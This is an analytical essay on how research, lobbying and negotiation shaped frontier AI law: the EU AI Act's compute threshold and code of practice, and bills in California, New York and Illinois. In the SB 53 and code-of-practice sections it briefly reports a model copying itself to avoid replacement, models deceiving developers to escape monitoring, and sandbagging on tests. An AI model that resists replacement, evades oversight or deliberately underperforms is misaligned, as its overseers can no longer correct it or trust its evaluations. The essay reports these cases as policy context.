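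Parliament's position of June 2023 contained the idea of a computing threshold but no number. Developers would have to state how much computing power they had used, and a new AI Office would issue guidelines on what counted as a "large training run". *AI Act Trilogue* (Bas, 2023), written that October for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organisation that drafts policy on extreme risks, quotes these passages and proposes starting at 10^24, a level that seven existing models exceeded. Bas cited research showing a strong correlation between training computation and a model's performance. He thought a lower figure would be harder to enforce and would cover models that mattered less. He also warned that some narrow systems, such as those for drug discovery, need little computation and can still be dangerous.

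That same month, Google argued against any such threshold in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). More computation gives a more capable model only if the design, training method and data stay the same, and Google pointed out that all of these keep changing. If a better method halved the computation needed in the example above, an equally capable model would need only 6 × 10^24 operations and would fall outside the presumption. Google preferred to test what models can do, but admitted that such tests were "not commonly established".

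The objection was technically sound, and Bas had conceded part of it. But in November 2023, negotiators could write a computing threshold into law, and they had no agreed capability test to use instead.

On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order that set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. About a week later, Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, drew up four criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. The presidency's text of 28 November used 10^26. The American order is the most likely source of that figure, because it had been signed four weeks earlier by a government that the EU was watching closely, but I have found no document that confirms this.

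By 6 December the threshold had dropped to 10^25. The draft doesn't identify who asked for the change or cite any evidence for it. The presidency had told the ambassadors that it would need to make concessions to Parliament on delegated acts, which give governments less control over later updates, and had asked whether they could accept some measurement of energy consumption. The December draft includes both delegated acts and energy reporting, so Parliament was evidently winning concessions that week. The lower threshold was probably part of the same bargain, since it would put more companies under the strict rules, as Parliament wanted. It is unlikely to have come from France, Germany or Italy, which all still opposed the presidency's approach just before the ambassadors met on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

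There was also a practical reason to lower the threshold. By public estimates at the time, no released model exceeded 10^26, so the presumption would have applied to no models at first, although the law was supposed to cover the most advanced ones in existence. At 10^25 it would apply to GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others, according to Hacker (2023), a law professor who commented the day after the deal and thought the threshold was still too high. He relied on a study by the think tank The Future Society, so figures on how many models each threshold would cover were available in Brussels.

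If negotiators used evidence to choose 10^25, it was most likely this kind of count. No known study had found that models become dangerous at that threshold. Consistent with this reading, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as a way "to capture the most advanced models" and cites an estimate that training one costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission wrote this after the law had passed, so it may not reflect how the negotiators reasoned.

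*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals for thresholds at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25, the last from the campaign group PauseAI, and the American order set its threshold at 10^26. Almost any power of ten in that range would have matched somebody's proposal, so the Act's use of 10^25 does not show that it came from whoever had suggested that number beforehand.

The threshold covered few models at first. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) found that by July 2024 one developer had officially reported a model above it, Inflection-2, and that estimates put several others there. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected, because many had spent over $10 million on a training run and very few had spent $100 million. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which the rules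 cover. His prediction has held up better than Hacker's complaint. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

### Early warnings and the arrival of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

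Uuk argues that the gap in the law was already known when ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". The dates support the claim that it was known. Governments had been discussing general-purpose AI for a year, and ChatGPT came out only six days before they agreed their general approach, so Article 4b can't have been a response to it. Members of Parliament had been debating the subject since the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

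It is less clear that the warnings of August 2021 caused any of this. Slovenia's suggestion came three months after the consultation, but its officials could have noticed the problem themselves, since large language models were already well known to specialists. A memo or an interview with someone from the Slovenian presidency might settle the question. Uuk has a reason to think the warnings mattered, because his own institute gave some of them.

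Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, emphasises the damage caused by ChatGPT's timing. According to Silicon Continent's summary of an interview he gave in September 2025, ChatGPT created "enormous time pressure", and lawmakers attached a new section to an almost finished law instead of adapting their existing risk categories or starting a separate, more careful process. As the author of the original design, Mazzini has his own reasons to see it this way, and he now doubts whether the technology should be regulated at all.

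The drafts do contain signs of haste. In the text of 6 December, a model could count as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those in "points a) and b)", but that criterion was itself point b). The drafters had deleted the old point b), about a model's reach in the EU market, without updating the reference. The error was harmless, but the same negotiators also changed the most important number in the chapter tenfold in eight days.

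The political calendar explains that rush better than ChatGPT, which had been released a year earlier. The Commission's and Parliament's terms were both due to end in 2024, and Mazzini himself says everyone was keen to pass a law before then. The dispute with France, Germany and Italy had also used up most of November.

Mazzini's and Uuk's accounts are compatible, because Uuk mostly explains why the Act covers general-purpose AI, while Mazzini explains why he thinks it does so badly. Without ChatGPT, the Act would probably still have included something like Article 4b. Parliament might have settled for a similar clause and left the details to the Commission. The duties on models themselves seem less likely without the attention that ChatGPT brought. When this policy window opened, groups that had already spent more than a year on the problem had proposals ready.

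### What companies asked for and what they got

Corporate Europe Observatory said in a press release that 66 percent of the meetings members of Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests. Its full report puts the count at 185 of 277 meetings. The share was 56 percent in 2019–2022. Civil society groups had about one in ten of the meetings in 2023.

The press release slightly misstates what the figure measures. The researchers counted any meeting whose recorded subject mentioned artificial intelligence, so some may have had nothing to do with the Act. They collected the data on 12 October, before the main dispute over foundation models, and 225 of the 277 meetings took place before Parliament's vote in June. The figure therefore shows a lot about who had access while Parliament was writing its position and very little about the final weeks. Senior Commission officials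 held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and one was with academics or research institutes.

Parliament softened its plans while this lobbying was going on. In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, the most of any month that year, and Parliament then chose lighter duties for foundation models. The lobbying could have caused this, but the meetings don't prove it. Right-wing members such as Axel Voss disliked the proposal anyway, and an alarming proposal would attract lobbyists whether or not they changed it.

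During the trilogue, Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' four-column format, with its own wording in the fourth column. On 13 October, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a tiered approach, Microsoft sent governments a paper arguing for regulating only the most capable models. These companies could comment on a closed negotiation almost as it happened, which few research groups can do.

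The December draft shows how some of their requests turned out:

| Request | Text of 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses (Google) | Duties for the models themselves |
| No threshold based on computing power (Google) | Threshold of 10^25 |
| No threshold based on the number of users (Google) | Automatic threshold removed |
| Remove references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Testing required, but not by outsiders |
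| Put the details in codes of practice (Google) | Codes available as a way to meet binding duties |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft) | Public summary of training content |
| No reporting of environmental impact (Google, Meta) | Energy reporting for models with systemic risk |

Companies lost on the main question, whether the law should regulate models at all. Their clearest success was on independent experts, where a deletion from the text matches a specific request they made. The number of business users remained, but only as one of several criteria that officials can consider when deciding whether a smaller model poses a systemic risk, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

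Corporate Europe Observatory published its report in November, before the final deal, when it looked as if the three governments might remove the rules on foundation models entirely. Its conclusion that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" was reasonable at the time but too strong given the text that was finally agreed.

Wang (2025) argues in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* that smaller European firms had more influence than the largest American companies. The paper is an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, which its supervisor marked 95 out of 100. Wang used process tracing based on official papers, company documents, lobbying records and press reports, not interviews with negotiators. The thesis therefore deserves less weight than a study with access to the negotiators, but its argument is worth testing.

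According to Wang, the EU institutions resisted the American companies until June 2023 and gave way only after firms such as Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany joined them. The European firms had better access to their own governments, their information seemed more credible, and they shared the EU's wish to depend less on foreign technology.

Other sources support part of this. In *AI Act at risk* (2023), the law firm Taylor Wessing also attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from domestic AI companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and co-founding adviser to Mistral, helped initiate an open letter in which 150 European companies attacked Parliament's draft.

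But Parliament had already retreated from its high-risk proposal before June, when Mistral was only weeks old. The change in the threshold also fits poorly with Wang's argument. A firm trying to catch up with OpenAI would much prefer a threshold of 10^26 to one of 10^25, and Clark guessed that a Mistral model released in early 2024 had already passed the lower figure. If European firms had controlled the outcome, the threshold should not have fallen. They did benefit when most openly released models were exempted from the documentation duties, but so did Meta. The American and European companies wanted many of the same things, and it is impossible to tell from the drafts which of them persuaded the governments.

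### The Stanford assessment

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, researchers at Stanford University found in 2023 that the developers of existing models mostly would not comply with Parliament's draft. Developers rarely disclosed enough about the data, computing power and deployment of their models, and many scored especially low on copyrighted data and energy use.

The text of 6 December covers both of these weak points. Developers had to publish a summary of their training content, and those with systemic-risk models had to report energy consumption. In the adopted law, energy consumption is part of a model's technical documentation. The study measured compliance with duties that Parliament had already drafted, so its results can't be the source of those duties.

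The results might still have helped keep the duties in the law. A negotiator for Parliament could have used them to argue that companies would not disclose such information voluntarily, though an opponent could also have used them to argue that the rules were unworkable, since almost nobody met them. I have found no record of either side doing so.

There is clearer evidence that an earlier Stanford paper influenced the text. It had introduced the term "foundation model" for models trained on broad data, generally "using self-supervision at scale", that people can adapt to many downstream tasks. Parliament largely followed this definition. Negotiators later dropped the term, but the phrase about self-supervision was still in the definition of a general-purpose AI model on 6 December. The phrase is so technical that it probably came from the paper. The drafters took a concept and its wording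 from the paper, but not a finding about danger.

### A launch, two public appeals and the research

ChatGPT's launch is one of several possible causes of the 2023 changes. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk among others, calling for a six-month pause in AI development. That spring the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published a policy brief with more than 50 signatories. According to TIME, the brief argued that some risks arise while developers are building a model, for instance when they collect private data, so only rules on the models themselves could address them. The last two possible causes in the table are technical research.

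| Possible cause | Came first | Text matches | Route documented | Rivals weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's launch | Before Parliament's position, but after most work on the Council's | Yes, in the duties for generative models | Yes | Mostly |
| Pause letter | Before Parliament's position | No | Partly | No |
| AI Now brief | Before Parliament's position | Yes, in general terms | Not shown | No |
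| Research on computation and performance | Yes | The criterion, but not the number | Partly | Partly |
| Stanford assessment | Not before the duties it tested | Partly | Not shown | No |

ChatGPT does best on these tests. It was partly a demonstration of what a model could do, and OpenAI showed it to members of Parliament in lobbying meetings. But OpenAI did not release it to test whether it was dangerous. Its effect on the Act was more like the effect of Snowden's disclosures on the GDPR, because it drew sudden attention to a subject that specialists were already working on.

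The pause letter asked for a measure that does not appear in the Act. Silicon Continent mentions the letter as part of the alarm that made lawmakers hurry. This is plausible, but general alarm cannot be matched to a particular clause. The AI Now brief is a better match, because about two months later Parliament did regulate models directly. However, the Council had already been moving towards separate rules, and many people would have thought of the brief's main argument after ChatGPT.

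Of all the technical findings, research on training computation has the strongest case for having influenced the text. The threshold would make little sense if computation did not correlate with performance, and Bas presented that research to negotiators several weeks before the first draft that included a numerical threshold. The main alternative explanation is that the drafters copied the whole idea from the American order. Even if they did, the same research probably informed the American threshold.

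Findings about specific dangers also seem to have influenced the Act indirectly. A recital in the December draft lists risks such as models that copy themselves, help people acquire biological weapons or find weaknesses in software. Safety researchers had been testing for all of these, but the drafters attributed the list to "international approaches", and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, issued on 30 October, contains nearly the same list. The G7 negotiations are therefore probably the best place to start looking for the experiments that led to the recital.

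## Frontier AI bills in California, New York and Illinois

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois wrote bills about frontier models from the start, whereas European negotiators added their rules on AI models to a law about the uses of AI. The state legislators also borrowed from one another's drafts. California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in 2024. The governor vetoed it, but later bills reused much of it.

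### SB 1047 and the demand for evidence

Three outside groups sponsored Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth-led advocacy group. According to a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm.

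That committee tightened the bill with amendments that required outside audits from 2028 and let a new state body update the computing threshold from 2027. The analysis begins with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, which is expert opinion rather than technical evidence. Direct evidence was hard to get because the bill concerned models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". In August, Wiener accepted more amendments, several at the request of the AI developer Anthropic.

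Experts were divided over the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, lobbied against it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Taken literally, this means the bill failed for lack of evidence. But technology companies and investors had campaigned hard against it, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concludes that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". The veto message can't settle which explanation is right, because a governor who gave in to lobbyists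 would be unlikely to admit it.

### The governor's working group

Newsom then asked three experts, including Li, to lead a working group on frontier models. The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) do not endorse any bill in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Their evidence includes history, such as that of the tobacco and energy industries, because they think the science of testing AI is still immature.

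The most alarming technical evidence came from the developers. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was strong enough to trigger an early warning for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* quotes the group's conclusion that evidence of weapons risks and of loss of control had grown since its March draft.

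MultiState was surprised by how closely the group's principles matched SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. Transformer noticed the same similarity, except that the group said little about legal liability. But the group included an opponent of SB 1047, whose call for safety rules carried more weight than one from a sponsor of the bill would have.

### How SB 53 followed the report, and where it didn't

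Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a statement of intent. It soon became mainly a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, with a plan for a public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37–0 in that form. On 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report, he amended it to make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. An Assembly committee strengthened the bill on 16 July. Amendments on 5 September weakened it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

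The report may not be the only reason Wiener acted in July. On 1 July the US Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal bill, so he could expand SB 53 without expecting Congress to override it immediately. New York's legislature had also just passed a similar bill.

| Working group's recommendation | SB 53 on 8 July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish how developers assess and reduce risks | A detailed safety protocol | Kept, with less detail |
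| Publish tests done before release | Results of risk assessments | Summaries |
| Collect incident reports from users as well as developers | Developers must report; the public may | Kept, but for fewer kinds of incident |
| Have outsiders evaluate models | Developers disclose how they use outsiders | Same in substance, after legislators added audits and then removed them |
| Protect whistleblowers who report risks as well as illegal acts | Covers employees and contractors | Covers only employees who handle safety risks |
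| Make thresholds easy to update | Attorney General can redefine "large developer" | Department of Technology can only recommend changes |
| Avoid generic thresholds based on company size | Computing power only | Most duties also require revenue above $500 million |

The final law partly matches the first six recommendations and goes against the seventh. Some of the matches are weaker evidence of the working group's influence than they seem. The bill already included whistleblower protections before the group published its draft, and SB 1047 had included them too, along with requirements for safety protocols and incident reports.

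Public reporting of incidents is a better candidate for influence. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 required only developers to report incidents. The working group recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and three weeks later Wiener's bill let any member of the public report an incident. The final law kept this provision. The group based its argument on other fields, such as the monitoring of medical equipment, so the provision reflects expert policy advice more than findings about AI.

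In their July analysis, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted doubts from the working group's report about relying on computing power alone. They presented a second requirement, annual revenue above $100 million, as a response to those doubts, and noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure. But in the same report, the working group had specifically cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build risky models too.

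The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, called the report the foundation of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, said the bill diverged from the report's findings and quoted the same passage on computing power that the committee's staff had used.

### Two clauses that may owe something to tests

One clause in the July text closely resembles published experiments. It requires developers to report a safety incident when one of their models deceives them to escape controls or monitoring, unless the deception occurs during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

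Researchers had been running evaluations of that kind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes one experiment in which a model about to be replaced copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor. Whoever drafted the clause evidently knew how researchers study deception. Without the exception, a company that provoked such behaviour in a test might have had to report the experiment as an incident.

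The closest provision in SB 1047, from the June 2024 text, was less specific. It covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that increased the risk of grave harm.

Of the four tests, the clause passes the one on timing, because the experiment was public by January 2025, before the clause appeared. Its text also matches the experiment unusually well. The route is undocumented, because the committee's staff discussed the experiment only after the clause was in print, but it most likely ran through the bill's sponsors, some of whom specialise in AI safety. Theory alone could have inspired the clause, since safety researchers had worried about deceptive models long before anyone demonstrated one, but theory explains the exception less well. Neither lobbying nor party bargaining seems a likely source. Of all the provisions in the three state laws, this is probably the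 best candidate for influence by technical safety evidence. In September legislators narrowed the clause to deception that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The path from evidence to law is better documented for the second clause. On 16 July the committee added a duty for developers to publish their capability thresholds, the test results at which they would treat a model as dangerous. In their analysis, the staff quote the warnings from Google and OpenAI and cite the working group's report for both. We can therefore trace the evidence from the companies' documents to the report, the analysis and then the amendment.

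However, the staff were more interested in the companies' method than in their results. They observed that developers judged risk by setting thresholds, and concluded that the law should make those thresholds public. They could have made the same argument even if neither model had been close to dangerous. The companies' practice influenced the text, and the finding that their models were approaching a danger level may only have added urgency.

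The final law still requires large developers to describe their thresholds, but it omits the July amendments' requirement that they tell the state when a model first crosses one.

### The September cuts

In September the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes that legislators had made since July "to address opposition concerns". The legislators had removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

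These cuts weakened the bill, and new evidence can't easily explain them. The staff's July and September analyses describe the same experiments in almost the same words. In one experiment, students at MIT used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another, researchers altered a drug-design system so that it produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours.

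Several cuts match what the Chamber of Commerce had asked for in July. Legislators granted its requests for summaries in place of full results, permission to use existing model reports, a definition of an employee that excludes contractors, and less power for the Attorney General. They refused its request for 60 days to correct a violation and kept the bill's focus on large companies despite the Chamber's criticism of that focus. The Chamber thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further.

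OpenAI's main request had a smaller effect. In August it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that the final law lets the state accept a federal rule in place of its own, but only for incident reporting. The law makes no such allowance for companies that sign the European code. Singer was also a lead writer of the working group's report.

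The report and the final text conflict most clearly on audits. The working group had argued that outside evaluators are more numerous, more diverse and more independent than a company's own staff. The committee turned this into a yearly audit of whether a developer was following its own safety protocol. This already departed from the recommendation, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised without checking whether those tests would detect a dangerous model.

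People who commented on the working group's draft had warned that there were few qualified auditors and no agreed standards. The committee accepted this and delayed the duty until 2030. If the shortage had been the main objection, legislators could have delayed the duty longer instead of deleting it. I have found no record of who asked for the deletion, but two people at the September hearing described where the amendments had come from. Wiener said he had worked intensively with stakeholders, "including the administration" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025, transcript). Adam Billen of Encode said the last changes came from negotiations with the governor's staff and others.

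Billen also said that the changes brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations, which is partly true. The group had advised lawmakers to concentrate on risks that go beyond those of older technologies such as search engines, and the Chamber had quoted that advice in July. The September text excludes harm from information that is already public in much the same form. SB 1047's final version had a similar exclusion, but the Chamber, which opposed the bill, still seems to have used the report effectively. The September text also gives smaller frontier developers some duties, though these mostly cover basic facts such as a model's release date and the languages it supports.

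By then, a researcher with a new finding could have done very little. The committee heard the bill on 11 September, six days after it was amended, and allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. When the committee's vice chair asked about the worst that could happen, Wiener mentioned weapons and attacks on banks or the electric grid, but cited no test. The committee passed the bill 12–1.

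### Whether the governor mattered more than the evidence

Newsom had already vetoed one of Wiener's bills, so the amendments may have followed Newsom's wishes rather than the report's evidence. His wishes and the evidence are hard to separate because he had commissioned the report, but they would lead to different laws on a few points.

The evidence does not seem to have been decisive, since SB 53 uses a general revenue threshold and does not require independent evaluation. Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 do not seem to have been decisive either. He had objected to using size as a measure of danger, but he signed a law that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added the revenue test. The best explanation is that he wanted a law that the largest companies could accept and that his own experts had broadly supported. SB 53 met both conditions once the audits and the larger penalties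 were removed. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

The report still probably made a large difference to whether the law passed. Before it came out, Wiener had confined himself to protecting whistleblowers, and MultiState suggests that the report gave him "the green light" to go further. Without the report, California might well have passed only the whistleblower bill in 2025.

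The report's measurements are less likely to have made the difference. Wiener had put most of the group's recommendations into SB 1047 a year before Google and OpenAI published the warnings the report quoted. He lacked the governor's agreement in 2024, and a report from the governor's own experts was well suited to getting it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a few weeks before Wiener expanded SB 53. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that the New York bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gave them 15 days. The committee then added a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which is in the final law. Committee staff explain the reasoning in their analysis, so this change, which came from comparing two bills, is one of the best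 documented in the sequence.

The same committee staff also cited New York's audit requirement as a reason for California to have one. They may have been mistaken, because they linked to an earlier version of the New York bill, and New York may already have dropped the requirement from the version that passed.

Newsom signed California's SB 53 while Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding what to do with New York's RAISE Act. Singer and Phillips-Robins thought this might help the RAISE Act's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match California. But opponents could just as easily argue that New York should go no further than California had.

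Hochul signed the act on 19 December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, subject to a chapter amendment that legislators introduced in January 2026.

| | Passed in June 2025 | After the chapter amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Main test of which models are covered | At least $100 million spent on training | More than 10^26 operations, as in California |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of grave harm is unreasonable | No ban |
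| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| New state office with power to make rules | No | Yes |

Negotiation explains these differences much better than evidence does. The new definitions follow California's, and IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the change a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California. A study showing that models had become safer might have justified dropping the ban on dangerous releases, but there is no sign that anyone produced one. Developers had an interest in a single set of rules for both states, and parts of the industry were lobbying hard against the bill.

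Federal pressure may also have helped. On 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an order that threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the order weakened AI laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas but did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It could still have made Hochul more cautious about going beyond California. But the order is unlikely to be the main cause, because such talks take time and she and the legislature had probably settled part of their agreement before it was issued.

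New York's law still differs from California's because it kept the 72-hour deadline and created a new office that can make rules. But the ban on dangerous releases, the provision that depended most directly on evidence about what models can do, was dropped in private talks after both chambers had approved it. No committee hearings remained by then, so a researcher who wanted to defend the ban would have had to persuade the governor's office that autumn.

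### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, borrows heavily from the laws already enacted in California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028, which no other state does.

The idea of requiring audits was at least two years old. SB 1047 would have required them, also from 2028, and SB 53 briefly required them from 2030. Bommasani and colleagues mentioned in June 2025 that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills with yearly outside audits. Illinois legislators therefore had the idea before California's committee added it to SB 53, so they did not necessarily take it from that bill.

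The audits probably survived in Illinois mainly because of the governor's position. In California they disappeared while Wiener was negotiating with Newsom's staff, and in New York Hochul made her signature conditional on changes. On the day the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, Pritzker announced that he would sign it (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Opponents could then no longer hope to win further cuts through the threat of a veto.

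The order in which the states acted also helped. By 2026 California already required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and New York soon would. Illinois mostly added a requirement that they let auditors check their compliance. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these auditors confirm only whether a company meets its own standards, so a developer with a lax framework could pass. This should be easier for companies to accept than an outside test of whether their models are dangerous.

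Another possibility is that the states coordinated their laws. Dunne describes the three laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", with Illinois supplying the audits that the others lacked. Illinois lawmakers did consider the states' combined weight, and Dougherty (2026) reports their estimate that the three account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. But drafters who copy from the same two statutes will also produce similar laws without any plan.

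Accounts of the law's passage by journalists and law firms mention no test result or scientific testimony behind the audit duty. Such accounts might omit this evidence even if it was important, so the committee hearings in Springfield would be a better source. New findings may have influenced the vote more than the wording. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that recent advances in what models can do have renewed attention to their risks, which could help explain why the House passed a bill stricter than California's with no votes against it. The audit clause requires much the same as SB 1047 did in June 2024, before most of those advances, so its drafters did not need them to write it.

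## Changes made after an AI law has passed

Little of the wording in the three state laws can be clearly traced to researchers, but a statute usually leaves many details for others to settle. For example, the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks, but it does not list the tests developers should run or define a good one. The EU asked outside experts to draft the first detailed answers, which gave researchers more direct control over a text than in any of the earlier cases.

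### How experts drafted the EU code of practice

The answers are in a code of practice. Developers can follow it or show compliance with the Act in another way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators chose a code because they had added the rules on general-purpose AI late and left them vague, and because formal technical standards would have taken too long.

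The Commission's AI Office picked 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups and write the code. It chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the California working group's report, was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

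Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The chairs then published drafts in November, December and March. An initial consultation drew 427 written submissions, the November draft 354 and the December draft 336. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

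The chairs drafting the code had to work fast. The European Commission's timeline dates their second draft to 19 December, only five weeks after the first. In the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned participants that even suggestions the chairs had accepted might not appear in the final code.

Researchers wrote the text, so this case easily meets the requirement for a documented route of influence. Their influence is clearest in the rules for testing. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the final code requires developers to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Developers must also work at least as hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities as a likely attacker would. The chapter's examples of sound method include large samples, statistical power and keeping test questions out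 of the training data. Lobbying and party bargaining do not explain details like these well.

### Two provisions from draft to draft

Companies had more success narrowing the list of risks they must assess. The table tracks that dispute, using discrimination as the example, and a second dispute over testing by outsiders.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Testing by outside experts |
|---|---|---|
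| November 2024 | Treated as a systemic risk | Required before release |
| December 2024 | Treated as a systemic risk | Easier to avoid than in March |
| March 2025 | Optional to consider | Harder to avoid |
| July 2025 | Developers must consider it when listing possible risks | Required, with two exemptions |

The March draft moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration" (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes earlier papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to urge national governments to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk. The new text closely matches their request, which could plausibly have reached the chairs through their meetings with representatives of those governments.

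There is also a legal explanation. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those of the most advanced models. The chairs of the safety chapter called this part of the definition its "core component". A weak model can also discriminate, for instance when it ranks job applicants, so a drafter could have concluded in good faith that discrimination does not meet the definition. Research on whether discrimination gets worse as models become more capable would have addressed this point directly.

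In late March 2025, eight negotiators of the EU AI Act, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They said it "was never the intention" of their agreement to let developers choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In their view, a model's capabilities help decide whether the strict rules cover it, but the developer of any covered model must assess every systemic risk, including these.

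A spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would reply in due course and would not take a position until it saw the final draft. Marietje Schaake, one of the chairs, welcomed the letter's suggestions. Benifei had met AI Office staff that week and thought they might reverse the changes.

The drafters reversed some of the March changes in the final code. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. When signatories look for other risks, they must also draw on a longer list that includes discrimination and threats to democratic processes. The final code is stricter than the March draft but weaker than the November one. The letter may well have helped, but it made a legal argument, and its authority came from the people who signed it.

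In December 2023, the Act's negotiators dropped a reference to independent experts, as Microsoft wanted. The chairs brought the idea back in their first draft, which required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the March draft had weakened many safeguards but had made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Slaughter and May's *AI Act’s new GPAI code out finally* reports that industry groups were still calling these assessments "burdensome".

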